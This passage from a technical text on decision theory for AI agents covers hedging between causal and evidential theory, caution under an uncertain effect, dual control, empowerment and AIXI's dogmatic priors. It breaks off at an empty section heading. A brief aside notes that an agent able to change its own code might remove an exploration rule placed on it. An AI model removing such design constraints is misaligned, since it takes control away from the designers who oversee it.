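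With a low card in her hand, Alice knowingly pays 25 cents she could have saved. A deeper difficulty is that the earlier self must have foreseen every situation the agent might meet. An agent smaller than its environment can't do this, because it keeps running into possibilities it had never considered. Everitt and colleagues noted that nobody had fully formalized updateless theory or the related timeless decision theory. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study several versions of updateless theory for agents that reason with probabilities, partly because Löb's theorem was such an obstacle for agents that rely on proofs.

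### Hedging between the two readings

Designers who can't decide between the causal and the evidential reading could have the agent use both. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, argue that someone unsure which theory is right should hedge, giving more weight to the theory on which more is at stake. The simplest rule multiplies each score by the agent's credence in the theory and adds the results. If c is the credence in the evidential reading, the parasite case gives

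Pet: −7c − 4(1 − c) = −4 − 3c

Don't pet: −2c − 5(1 − c) = −5 + 3c

Petting has the higher expected utility only if c, the agent's credence in the evidential reading, is below one sixth. The threshold is this low because the agent loses 5 by petting if the evidential reading is right, but only 1 by refusing if the causal reading is right.

MacAskill and colleagues support hedging with pairs of cases. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box may hold a million doses of a life-saving drug, and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. In another, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the closed box may hold a million doses and the gum. The causal agent takes both boxes in each version, and the evidential agent takes only the closed box. Most people would presumably want to take only the closed box in the first version and both boxes in the second. Those choices fit hedging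 but neither theory on its own.

MacAskill and colleagues then argue that hedging usually favours the evidential side for an agent that cares about everyone. Suppose that the transparent box holds one life-saving dose and the closed box may hold ten. With a 99% reliable predictor, taking one box is better by 8.8 lives on the evidential reading, and taking both is better by one life on the causal reading. If a hundred agents who all choose alike each face this problem, one agent's taking one box is evidence for 880 more lives saved, while its taking both still causes only one more life to be saved. A credence in evidential theory of just over 0.1% is then enough to favour one box. The correlation can also be weak if there are enough agents. For an agent with a credence of 1% whose choice raises the chance of each other agent taking one box by only one percentage point, they calculate that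 1,025 other agents would be enough.

All of this assumes that the two scores are on the same scale. In moral philosophy, theories are hard to compare because a theory of rights and a theory of welfare have no common unit. MacAskill and colleagues reply that causal and evidential theory disagree only about which probabilities to use, so the agent can apply the same utility function in both. This is convincing for an agent with a programmed utility function, because it has only one such function. The reply is harder to defend when we infer an agent's utilities from its choices, since no set of choices can fit both theories wherever they conflict. For these agents, MacAskill and colleagues suggest fitting the utilities to judgements on which the two theories agree.

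One objection is that the common scale is biased toward the evidential side. If total and average utilitarianism are put on the same scale in a world with one person, the total view dominates in any world with many people, and some philosophers take this to show that the scale was wrong. MacAskill and colleagues respond with a case where the common scale favours the causal side. An agent is choosing how much money goes to a good charity, while its evil twin faces the same choice with half the sums and gives to a cause that undoes the good. The twin always chooses as the agent does. The causal stake remains $10,000, but the evidential stake falls from $9,600 to $4,800. So the scale doesn't favour either theory, although the argument relies heavily on the claim that most correlated agents are friendly. If agents who tend to choose the opposite way were more common, even the evidential reading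 would favour taking both boxes.

The argument is also less secure in an infinite universe, which some leading cosmological theories imply. Infinitely many copies of the agent would save infinitely many lives whatever they chose, so the totals are equal. MacAskill and colleagues restore the difference between the choices by comparing them over larger and larger regions around the agent. This method can rank two worlds differently only because the same people, equally well off, are in different places.

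Hedging may be a mistake even with a good scale. An agent unsure which decision theory is right should presumably also be unsure how to act on that uncertainty, and so on without end. A rival rule is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. Under that rule, an agent with 40% credence in the evidential reading would pet the kitten. MacAskill and colleagues call the regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. They also leave open in what sense the agent "ought" to hedge, since each theory is already an account of what is rational.

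A machine also cannot learn the credence from its percepts, because both readings start from the same world model and predict the same record of actions and percepts. Designers who want the agent to hedge between the readings will have to choose the credence themselves. In the parasite case, the agent pets the kitten if they choose 0.15 and refuses if they choose 0.2.

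## Choosing when the strength of one's effect is uncertain

An agent may know what an action does when it works without knowing whether it will work. Suppose the heating controller has to warm a back bedroom through a motorised valve that sometimes sticks, and no sensor shows whether the valve is open. If it is open, running the boiler raises utility by D. If it is stuck, running the boiler changes nothing in the room. With q for the probability that the valve is open and c for the cost of the fuel, running the boiler is worthwhile when

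qD > c

If D is 50 and c is 2, the controller should run the boiler whenever q is above 0.04, even though it may be 95% sure that it will achieve nothing. If the fuel were free, any q above zero would be enough, as in the slippery corridor, because all actions tie in the cases where the agent has no influence. (The same arithmetic favours acting on a minute q if D is enormous, which many people find hard to accept.)

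This reasoning assumes that when the agent has no influence, all actions do equally well apart from their cost. Suppose instead that if the valve is stuck, the heat goes to the front room and overheats it, for a loss of 3. Running the boiler then scores 50q − 3(1 − q) − 2, and the threshold for q more than doubles, to about 0.094.

It also assumes that choosing to act is no evidence about q. Suppose q is 0.05, and the fault that makes valves stick also affects the controllers, so that 80% of controllers with a stuck valve run the boiler, compared with 40% of those with an open one. Then only about 2.6% of the controllers that run the boiler have an open valve. A causal agent uses the 5% figure and runs the boiler, while an evidential agent uses the 2.6% figure and leaves it off.

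A chance that an action does harm counts against it more than a chance that it does nothing. If the valve is open with probability 0.06, the boiler is worth running, because the expected gain of 50 × 0.06 = 3 is more than the cost of the fuel. If there is also a 0.03 chance that running it bursts a pipe and loses 50, the expected gain falls to 1.5, which is less than the cost of the fuel.

### Brainard's result

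More often an agent knows that it has some influence but not how much, and it has to decide how hard to push. Suppose it wants to change some quantity by y. An effort of u changes the quantity by gu, where g is the unknown strength of its effect, and the agent's utility is minus the squared error, (y − gu)². If g has mean m and variance v, the expected loss is

E(y − gu)² = (y − mu)² + vu²

The term (y − mu)² is the square of the average error, and vu² is the extra loss from not knowing how strongly the effort will work. Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives the best effort:

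u = my / (m² + v)

Economists associate this result with Brainard's *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), though Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf trace the formula to a 1962 work by Fisher in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (2026).

For example, suppose a heater has to raise the temperature by 10 degrees, and each unit of effort adds either 1 degree or 3, with equal probability. The mean strength is 2 and the variance is 1. An agent that used only the mean would choose an effort of 5 and miss by 5 degrees in either case, for a squared error of 25. The best effort is 4, which misses by 6 degrees if the heater is weak and by 2 if it is strong, for an average squared error of 20. With this choice, the average rise is 8 degrees instead of 10, but the errors are less spread out.

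Martin (1999) shows in *Caution and gradualism in monetary policy under uncertainty* that the size of the reduction depends only on the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of g divided by its mean. If the standard deviation is half the mean, as for the heater, the agent should make 80% of the effort it would make if it knew that g equalled its mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, it should make half that effort.

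| Variance of g (mean 2) | Best effort | Expected loss | Expected loss with effort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 16 | 1 | 80 | 400 |

Doing nothing loses 100, so once the standard deviation is larger than the mean, an agent that ignores the variance does worse on average than one that stays idle. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) quotes the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, who said the cautious approach is to work out the response that would be right without uncertainty "and then do less".

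The formula makes the best effort a weighted average of the ideal efforts, y/g, for each possible strength g. Each weight is the probability of that strength times g². For the heater, the ideal efforts are 10 and 3⅓ and the weights are in the ratio 1 to 9, which gives 4. Stronger effects get more weight because the same error in effort does more damage when the effect is stronger. A strength of zero gets no weight, so a chance of having no influence does not change the best effort.

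Suppose the heater has a strength of 2 with probability one half and is otherwise broken. Its mean strength is 1, so an agent that used only the mean would choose an effort of 10 and overshoot badly if the heater worked. The best effort is 5, the same as if the agent were sure that the heater worked. Doubt about whether an action works at all is therefore no reason to put less effort into it. If switching on the heater adds a fixed amount to the loss, there is a threshold for acting, as in the valve example. Before this addition, an effort of 5 cuts the expected loss from 100 to 50, so the heater is worth switching on if the added amount is below 50.

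### Certainty equivalence

Many kinds of uncertainty do not change which action is best. Suppose the weather adds a random amount e to the temperature, with a mean of zero, and that e is independent of g. This raises the expected loss by the variance of e, whatever the agent does. With a variance of 36, the expected losses from efforts of 4 and 5 rise from 20 and 25 to 56 and 61, so an effort of 4 is still better by 5.

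If the agent knows g exactly and only the weather is uncertain, it can act as if each unknown quantity were equal to its mean. Herbert Simon and Henri Theil proved versions of this principle, called certainty equivalence, in the 1950s. It saves a great deal of computation, because an engineer can build one program to make the best estimates of the state and another to choose the action from those estimates alone.

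The principle holds only when the system is linear, the loss is quadratic and the uncertain term is simply added to the outcome. According to *The Effect of Uncertainty on Monetary Policy* (2000), economists' models of interest-rate policy had generally included only this kind of uncertainty until shortly before the paper appeared. In such models, uncertainty about future shocks could not explain why central banks move interest rates so smoothly.

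With a linear utility, the variance of g does not affect the choice. Suppose a pump moves g litres for each unit of effort, each litre adds 1 to utility, and each unit of effort subtracts 1.5. If g has a mean of 2, each unit of effort raises expected utility by 0.5, so the pump should run at full power however uncertain g is. The heater's caution comes from the squared error, under which a miss of 6 degrees is nine times as bad as a miss of 2. Designers who put a squared error in the utility function therefore make the agent cautious, even if they do not intend to.

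### When uncertainty calls for more effort

A correlation between the strength of the effect and the need for it can also remove or reverse this caution. Suppose y is also uncertain, with mean 10 and covariance k with g. The best effort is then (10m + k) / (m² + v). For the heater this is (20 + k) / 5, so the agent should make an effort of more than 5 if k is above 5, but only 3 if k is −5.

Martin explains the economic version, which Brainard had already noted. A central bank raises interest rates to bring inflation down, but it is unsure how long inflation will last on its own and how strongly interest rates affect it. If these two quantities tend to be high together, a large rise works best when the bank needs it most, so it acts like insurance. Some correlation is normal when an economist estimates both from the same data. Even so, Martin calls this an optimistic way to control an economy.

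Reinhart (2003), in *Making Monetary Policy in an Uncertain World*, observes that much work since 1967 has shown that caution is not always best. For example, caution can be wrong when an error may grow if the agent leaves it alone. Suppose the heater's strength is exactly 2, effort costs 4u², and the utility counts the error an hour later, after the remaining error has been multiplied by a. If a is certain to be 1, the best effort is 2.5. If a is equally likely to be 0 or 2, its mean is still 1, but the mean of a² is 2, so the agent should give the remaining error twice the weight and raise its effort to 3⅓.

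If the agent can act repeatedly, caution may affect the timing of its effort more than the total. After an effort of 4, the heater is still 2 degrees short on average. If g takes a new random value every hour and no heat escapes, the next efforts average 0.8 and then 0.16, and the whole series adds up to 5. Martin finds the same pattern for inflation. The total response is as large as it would be without uncertainty if a shock to inflation is permanent, and smaller if the shock fades by itself. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* also derives gradual adjustment as the best policy in a model with many periods. If g stayed the same from hour to hour, the agent could learn it from the results, which may be a reason to make a larger effort at the start.

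In Martin's model, the published interest rate can also be a misleading measure of a bank's caution. Inflation responds to the real rate, which is the published rate minus expected inflation. A cautious bank lets some inflation continue, so people expect more of it, and the bank may have to raise the published rate by more in total than a bolder bank would.

### The evidence from interest rates

Economists have tested Brainard's result most in monetary policy, because central banks have good data and a clear instrument but only rough estimates of its effect. In the early studies that Martin reviews, researchers found little sign that accounting for uncertain effects called for a more active policy in the United States or Britain, but a 1998 study of Australia found that it did.

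Montiel Olea and colleagues ran a much more detailed test using 90 sets of official US forecasts from 1980 to 2022. At each date, they asked how far the Federal Reserve should have moved its interest rate to keep unemployment and inflation near their targets over the next five years. Their plug-in rule treats the estimated effects of a rate change as exact. Their cautious rule, which extends Brainard's formula to many targets, moved the rate about 71% as far.

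To compare the two rules where the true effects are known, they simulated 10,000 histories of an artificial economy fitted to US data. In each history they re-estimated the effects, applied both rules, and calculated the losses from the true effects. The cautious rule had the smaller loss 49.8% of the time, so it typically did no better than the other rule. But its average loss was lower, by 10.2% of the loss from doing nothing. They calculate that this reduction is worth as much as avoiding an inflation or unemployment gap of 0.47 percentage points for five years.

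Nearly all of this advantage comes from a few cases in which the plug-in rule does very badly. When the estimated effect is close to zero, the plug-in rule divides by a tiny number and gives a huge change. In the worst 1% of cases, its extra loss could be several times the loss from doing nothing. With one target and normally distributed estimation errors, its expected loss is infinite unless the true effect is exactly zero. The cautious rule replaces y/X with yX/(X² + σ²), which shrinks towards zero as X does. Here X is the estimated effect and σ is its standard error.

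Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, reach a similar conclusion with a different method. They drew many possible sets of true effects from an estimated model of the US economy. In at least 95.1% of these sets, a rule that averages over the uncertainty had a lower expected loss than the plug-in rule. They also tested the rules on the interest rate decision at the start of 2006. If each rate change came as a surprise, both rules gave higher rates than the Federal Reserve chose, but the averaging rule's path was smoother. If the central bank announced its plans in advance, the plug-in rule's recommendation changed shape and sign.

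In these tests on model economies, the assumed kind of uncertainty is correct by construction. The tests show that ignoring an estimate's variance makes outcomes much worse, but real estimates can also be wrong in ways that the variance doesn't reflect. Montiel Olea and colleagues find that the cautious rule is much more sensitive to bias, a systematic error in the estimate, than to noise. When an action is almost useless, a small bias can make it look useful, and the agent then acts firmly for no benefit. The researchers therefore advise policy-makers to prefer a noisy estimate with little bias to a precise one that may be biased.

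A good controller also makes its own influence harder to measure. Vansteenberghe (2026), in the survey *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, reports that the measured link between unemployment and inflation weakens as the central bank gets better at stabilising inflation. Similarly, if a controller kept a room at exactly 20 °C all winter, the record would show the boiler's output varying while the temperature stayed constant, and someone who knew nothing about boilers might conclude that they don't heat rooms. Vansteenberghe also finds that the more credible estimation methods often leave a range of possible values instead of a single number.

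### Preparing for the worst case

If the agent knows only that g lies in some range, it can't use Brainard's formula, which requires a mean and a variance. It can instead choose the effort whose worst possible error is smallest. If the heater's strength is anywhere between 1 and 3, that effort is 5, which misses the target by at most 5 degrees. Any smaller effort would miss by more than that if g is 1, and any larger effort would if g is 3.

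This is more than the 4 that was best when 1 and 3 were equally likely, so planning for the worst doesn't always mean doing less. Martin notes that economists who allowed for uncertainty about the whole model, not just its parameters, tended to recommend a more active policy.

If g can be anywhere between −1 and 3, the action might increase the error. Doing nothing leaves an error of 10. A positive effort u leaves an error of 10 + u if g is −1, and a negative effort leaves an error greater than 10 if g is 3. Under the worst-case rule, the agent therefore makes no effort. An agent that treated all values between −1 and 3 as equally likely would choose an effort of about 4.3 and expect a squared error of 57 instead of 100.

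The main argument for worst-case rules is that they give a guarantee without anyone having to invent a probability. They also suit cases where an opponent can influence g after seeing what the agent does, since the opponent will presumably pick the worst value. The usual objection is that they lead to inaction, because almost any action could backfire. In the heater example, the worst-case rule picks an effort of about 6.6 if g lies between 0.01 and 3, but picks zero if the bottom of the range is lowered to −0.01, a change that no thermometer could detect.

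An agent with more than one target is much more likely to end up doing nothing. Suppose it wants to raise two quantities by 1 each using a single lever, but the lever raises one by t per unit of effort and lowers the other by t. The total squared error from an effort u is then (1 − tu)² + (1 + tu)² = 2 + 2t²u², so any effort increases the error. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that when noisy data can't rule out such cases, doing nothing is the only policy with the best worst-case guarantee, however strong the evidence that acting would help.

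They still don't recommend doing nothing, because that wastes everything the agent knows. For a single instrument with normally distributed errors, they calculate that the expected loss from the cautious rule is never more than 10.4% above the loss from doing nothing. This figure relies partly on a numerical search, and the bound they can fully prove is 16.9%. In favourable cases, the cautious rule removes nearly all of the loss. This is a good answer to the charge of paralysis, at least where the agent has unbiased estimates of its effects.

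Another answer is to minimise regret, the difference between the agent's loss and the lowest loss it could have had if it had known g. Suppose the heater's strength g is between −1 and 3, its effort u is between 0 and 5, and the loss is the size of the error. If g is −1, any effort adds to the error, so the regret is u. If g is 2, full effort would hit the target exactly, so the regret is 10 − 2u. These are equal at an effort of 3⅓, where no other value of g gives a larger regret. An agent that minimises its worst regret therefore acts, unlike one that minimises its worst error. But this doesn't always work either, because Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that with several targets, several instruments and no limit on effort, an agent that minimises its worst regret also does nothing.

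Kitagawa and Martinalli rely less on the worst case. Their agent averages over whatever it can estimate from the data, and plans for the worst case only among the models that fit the data equally well.

To use any of these rules, designers must also define "doing nothing". Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that it usually means keeping the current policy. For a controller that has had the boiler on all week, it might mean leaving the boiler on or switching it off, and designers could use a worst-case rule to justify either choice, depending on which one they treat as the starting point.

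### Beliefs without exact probabilities

The agent can also be given a set of probabilities, which is less precise than a single probability but more informative than a bare range. Suppose the controller's evidence about the sticking valve supports any q from 0.01 to 0.10. With D = 50 and c = 2, the expected gain from running the boiler is then anywhere from −1.5 to 3. If every value in that interval were positive, the agent should clearly run the boiler. Because some are negative, the choice depends on a further rule. An agent that judges each action by its lowest expected utility leaves the boiler off. A more permissive rule accepts any action unless some other action is better for every probability in the set, so the agent may either run the boiler or leave it off.

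Reducing the fuel cost from 2 to 1 moves the interval to between −0.5 and 4, and the comparison is still undecided. Thornley described the same kind of gap between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, except that this one comes from the agent's beliefs instead of its values.

The question has become important in debates about actions with very long-run effects. Suppose an action has a certain local benefit of 1 and may also make the distant future better or worse by 1,000. Let d be the probability that it makes the future better minus the probability that it makes it worse. The action's expected utility is 1 + 1,000d. If the agent sees no reason to think either long-run effect is more likely than the other, it may set d to zero. The long-run effects then cancel, and the agent chooses based on the local benefit.

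Defenders of imprecise probabilities object that we usually do see differences. We can think of many specific ways an action might help and many ways it might do harm, but we have no good method for weighing them against each other. If the evidence allows any d from −0.01 to 0.01, the expected utility ranges from −9 to 11. Raising the local benefit to 5 still leaves a range that includes both negative and positive values.

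They also point to past judgements of this kind. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the far future. These people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and would probably not have thought of promoting science. More recently, public warnings about advanced AI may have encouraged some people to found the companies that build it. In both cases, the model left out the consideration that might reverse the verdict, so no probability in the agent's set would have allowed for it.

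One reply is that skilled forecasters make precise estimates of complicated events, such as the length of a war, and do much better than chance, which shows that intuition can weigh a lot of unwritten evidence. But there have been many past wars, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right, while nobody has received feedback on the value of the distant future. Another reply is that most effects fade, so that after a century the world is much the same whichever action the agent took. If so, d is very close to zero, and a range from −0.0005 to 0.0005 would give an expected utility between 0.5 and 1.5, enough to justify acting. This is probably right for heating a bedroom, but it is less convincing for actions that might influence which laws or institutions become permanent.

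A third reply is that the ends of the interval are as arbitrary as a single number would be. This is a fair objection to treating −0.01 and 0.01 as exact. But a moderate change to either end leaves the comparison undecided, whereas a small change to a single number can reverse the choice. For example, an agent that sets d to 0.002 calculates an expected utility of 3 for the action and takes it, while an agent that sets d to −0.002 calculates −1 and refuses.

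A machine has to output some action, whatever its beliefs. If its designers give it a set of probabilities, they must also write a rule for the cases the set leaves undecided, such as considering only the local benefit or asking a person. If they give it a single probability, the ordinary calculation always produces an answer, but in cases like this one the answer depends on a number that the evidence doesn't support.

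## Learning what one's actions do by acting

Caution doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which way its actions push. Suppose an agent has to raise a quantity by 10 in each of two rounds, and each unit of effort changes the quantity by either +2 or −2. The two signs are equally likely, the true one is the same in both rounds, and there is no noise. The mean effect is zero, so Brainard's formula gives an effort of zero. The agent does nothing in the first round and loses 100. Because it learns nothing about the sign by doing nothing, it makes the same choice in the second round and loses another 100.

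If the agent makes an effort of 0.1 in round one, the quantity moves up or down by 0.2. The squared error is 96.04 if the effort helps and 104.04 if it hurts, or 100.04 on average, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. But the agent learns from the result which direction its effort moves the quantity, so in round two it can choose correctly between an effort of 5 and −5 and lose nothing. Its total loss averages 100.04, compared with 200 for doing nothing in both rounds.

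The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of choosing without it. Here, knowing the sign adds 100 to expected utility in round two, and finding it out subtracts 0.04 in round one. Control engineers use the word "probe" for an action taken partly for what it reveals.

The delivery robot's detour past the sign works the same way. If the robot could learn for free whether the bridge was open, its expected utility would be 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 75 = 87 instead of 82. The information is therefore worth 5, and the detour lowers the robot's utility by only 1. If the road were so fast that the robot would take it whatever the sign showed, the information would be worth nothing. Free information can't have a negative value for an agent that can ignore it, unless getting it is evidence about something else, which is why the evidential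 agents refused to look inside the box in Newcomb's problem.

A probe has to be bigger when results are noisy. Suppose each result includes a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 1. The agent now learns so little from an effort of 0.1 that the expected loss in round two falls by only about 4. The best first effort is about 1.25. It adds 6.25 to the loss in round one and reduces the expected loss in round two from 100 to about 2, not counting the loss from the disturbance itself, which the agent can't affect.

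### Dual control

In 1960 and 1961 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum published a theory of what he called dual control, in which a controller acts both to steer a system and to learn about it. In *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Klenske and Hennig (2015) explain that simpler controllers fall short when they use only the mean of each unknown quantity, because they then learn only by accident, from whatever their ordinary actions reveal.

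The cautious controller has a different problem. Suppose its belief about the strength g of its effect is a bell curve with variance v, and the noise has variance Q. After an effort of u, the variance of its belief is

vQ / (vu² + Q)

With v = 4 and Q = 1, an effort of 1 reduces the variance to 0.8, an effort of 0.1 reduces it only to 3.85, and no effort leaves it at 4. High variance makes the controller cut its effort, which keeps the variance high. In the extreme case it never acts or learns, however far it is from the target. Engineers call this the turn-off phenomenon.

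The cautious rule is still optimal in the last round, because the agent has no later choice that the information could improve. An agent therefore has to plan at least two rounds ahead before probing can look worthwhile. Klenske and Hennig simulated a two-round problem of this kind and found that expected loss was lowest at a small effort, either positive or negative, rather than at zero.

### Beliefs as part of the state

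Probing needs no special rule if the agent treats its own belief as part of the state of the world. In a Bayes-adaptive decision process, each state is a pair (s, b), where s is the physical state and b is the agent's belief about what its actions do. The Bellman equation then becomes

V(s, b) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, b, a) × [u(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, b′)]

Here b′ is the belief the agent would hold, by Bayes' rule, after doing a and seeing s′. A better-informed belief has a higher value because the agent can choose better with it, and this raises the value of actions that lead to such beliefs.

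Suppose the delivery robot knows a lane that gets it to the customer on time in 55% of trips. It also finds a new tunnel and considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so it expects the tunnel to work half the time. With one delivery left, the robot should take the lane. With two left, it can try the tunnel first. If the tunnel works, its expected rate rises to 2/3 and the robot uses it again. If the tunnel fails, its expected rate falls to 1/3 and the robot returns to the lane. This plan gives an expected 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108 deliveries on time, compared with 1.10 for taking the lane twice. To follow it, the robot only has to track two extra numbers, the tunnel's successes and failures so far.

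Exact solutions are impractical because the number of possible beliefs grows too quickly. With ten untested routes instead of one, there are about 5 × 10²¹ records of successes and failures the robot might have after 100 trips, and it would have to compute a value for each. The problem is no easier when the unknown quantity can be any number. The belief changes non-linearly even if the physical system is linear, and Klenske and Hennig point out that there is no formula for the expected loss in a problem with just two rounds and one unknown number.

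### Planning with sampled models

The simplest approximation is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933 for comparing medical treatments. The agent draws one model at random from its belief, with more likely models drawn more often. It works out the best policy as if that model were true and follows it for a while. It then updates its belief on the results and draws again. The agent therefore occasionally tries options that might be very good, and as evidence comes in, it increasingly draws models that fit the evidence.

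But Thompson sampling ignores the value of information. In the example with the unknown sign, the agent draws either +2 or −2 and makes a full effort of 5 in the matching direction. Half the time it hits the target, and half the time it misses by 20 and loses 400, so it loses 200 on average in the first round and nothing after that. Over two rounds, that is the same loss as never acting and about twice the loss from the small probe. Over a hundred rounds, the average loss is still 200, while never acting would lose 10,000. Klenske and Hennig note that Thompson sampling can do well when a task keeps restarting, but not when an agent has a single continuous run and no way back to a known state.

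*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) introduced an algorithm called BAMCP, a more thorough approximation that uses the samples only in simulation.

1. Draw one model from the current belief.
2. Use it to simulate a possible future, choosing actions that have scored well in earlier simulations or that few simulations have tried. Beyond the part of the search tree already built, follow a simple default policy.
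3. Add the utility earned to the running average for each sequence of actions and results along the way.
4. Repeat many times, drawing a new model each time.
5. Take the first action with the highest average, observe what really happens, and update the belief.

The agent avoids most of the computation by never applying Bayes' rule inside a simulation. It doesn't need to, because simulations that drew different models follow different branches of the tree when their outcomes differ. If the simulated agent makes an effort of 0.1 and the quantity rises by 0.2, only simulations that drew +2 can reach that branch, so an effort of 5 always scores perfectly there. The average score for the small probe therefore includes the benefit of knowing the sign. According to *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018), BAMCP's choice converges to the Bayes-optimal one as the number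 of simulations grows without limit. In practice the agent can run only a limited number, so it may miss a probe whose benefit comes only after many steps.

### Measuring influence

An agent can also use its model to measure how much influence it has. It predicts what will happen given its action, then predicts again with the action averaged out. If the two predictions are always the same, the action makes no difference.

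Suppose there are two equally likely actions, and each produces its own outcome with probability 0.9 and the other outcome with probability 0.1. Without knowing the action, the model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. The average gain from knowing it, in bits, is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Perfectly reliable actions would give 1 bit, and if each outcome had probability 0.5 whatever the agent did, the result would be 0.

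Empowerment is the highest value of this quantity that the agent could reach by varying how often it uses each action. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later sensor readings, as if the agent were sending messages through the world to its future self. The policy that gives the maximum is used only to measure empowerment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) stresses that this also applies to people, since the maximising policy scores a person's situation and does not predict what the person will do.

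One problem with this measure is that it counts only effects that reach the sensors, as *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) points out. A heating controller that could switch a lamp beside its thermometer would have a full bit of influence over its readings even if its boiler were broken. Designers can avoid this by using the controller's model to measure its effect on the room instead. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) allows something similar, with a setting that selects which parts of the future state count.

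The other mistake is averaging over models too early. If the agent doesn't know the sign of its effect, efforts of 5 and −5 each lead to +10 or −10 with equal probability. The averaged predictions for the two actions are identical, so the agent appears to have no influence. But under either model alone, the choice between the two actions determines the outcome, which is one full bit of influence. The agent should therefore calculate its influence under each model separately and then average the results. If that average is high but the influence calculated from the averaged predictions is low, the agent has control but doesn't yet know how to use it, and this is when a probe is most useful.

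### Prior beliefs about control

An agent's decision to probe depends on what it expects of actions it has never tried. Two robots might both give an untested route a 50% chance of getting them there on time. The first believes that every untested route works on exactly half of all trips. It would learn nothing from a test, so it keeps to the lane with the 55% record. The second believes that each untested route either always works or never does. If it has two deliveries left, it can try a new route on the first, then repeat that route if it worked or return to the known lane if it didn't. It expects 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.275 on-time deliveries from this plan, compared with 1.10 from using the known lane twice.

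Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan used this idea to explain helplessness in *A Bayesian Formulation of Behavioral Control* (2009). In classic experiments, animals that had received electric shocks they could not control later failed to escape from shocks they could have avoided. Huys and Dayan define controllability by the prior probabilities that an animal or person assigns to different kinds of environment, including how reliably actions produce their results. They show that sound inference can produce a belief that looks like a malfunction. If experience in one place suggests that actions achieve little, an animal that carries this expectation to a new place will see little point in exploring there, so it will gather hardly any evidence against the expectation.

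*A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* later measured such priors in volunteers, who did two different tasks in which they could pay for an action that might prevent something unpleasant. The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the choices to estimate each person's prior probability that such actions work. The estimates were similar across the two tasks, and people in better moods had more optimistic priors. This correlation doesn't show whether pessimism about control lowers mood or the reverse.

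*Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection* found that people were more biased towards acting when their choices had less effect on the reward, so a belief in low control does not always make people passive. The paper explains this with two predictors of reward, one that uses the person's action and a simpler one that leaves it out. When actions matter little, the simpler predictor predicts about as well and needs less data, so people rely on it more and their behaviour becomes more reflexive.

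### A prior that prevents the test

An agent can give some probability to every computable environment, always choose the best action according to its beliefs, and still never test its options. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this for AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every program that could be producing its percepts.

They start with an ordinary AIXI mixture of environments, ξ, and any computable policy π, such as "always leave the boiler off". They then define a new environment ν. As long as the agent follows π, ν produces exactly the percepts that ξ predicts. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0 forever. The new prior is

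ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Nothing that happens while the agent follows π can tell ν and ξ apart, so the weight on ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) however long the agent lives. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so an agent that deviates from π can expect at most ε/(1 + ε), even if ξ promises it a perfect future. If ε is 0.05, the agent is about 95% sure that deviating leads to permanent punishment, and it expects less than 0.05 from it. It will keep the boiler off as long as it expects an average reward above 0.05 from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior.

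They also construct a prior that rates all actions equally. It scrambles the agent's actions with a hidden random string, so the predicted percepts are the same whatever the agent does. This is like the heater with the unknown sign, except that the sign is drawn afresh every round, so testing it in one round doesn't help the agent predict the next. This works only for an agent with a fixed lifetime, since the string has to be at least as long as the agent's life.

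No sensible designer would choose such priors, but nobody has found a principled way to separate natural priors from unnatural ones, and AIXI's priors depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language. Milder versions of the problem also occur with ordinary priors. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it avoids. Leike and Hutter cite a proof by Laurent Orseau that AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment.

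The usual remedy is to make the agent explore more than its beliefs recommend. Leike and Hutter mention an added exploration component and a policy of optimism about untested options, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds Thompson sampling. With ε at 0.05, about one draw in 21 would come from the ordinary mixture. The agent would sooner or later turn on the boiler, and a single reward above 0 would refute ν for good. (An agent able to change its own code might remove such an exploration rule.)

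A defender of Bayesian decision theory could answer that the dogmatic agent makes no mistake. If you were 95% sure that touching a switch would ruin everything forever, you would be foolish to touch it as an experiment. This seems right as a point about rationality, so the fault lies in the prior, which good reasoning won't necessarily correct. The example also shows why forced exploration is dangerous, since it makes the agent act despite its fear whether or not the fear is justified.

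### Experiments that can't be undone

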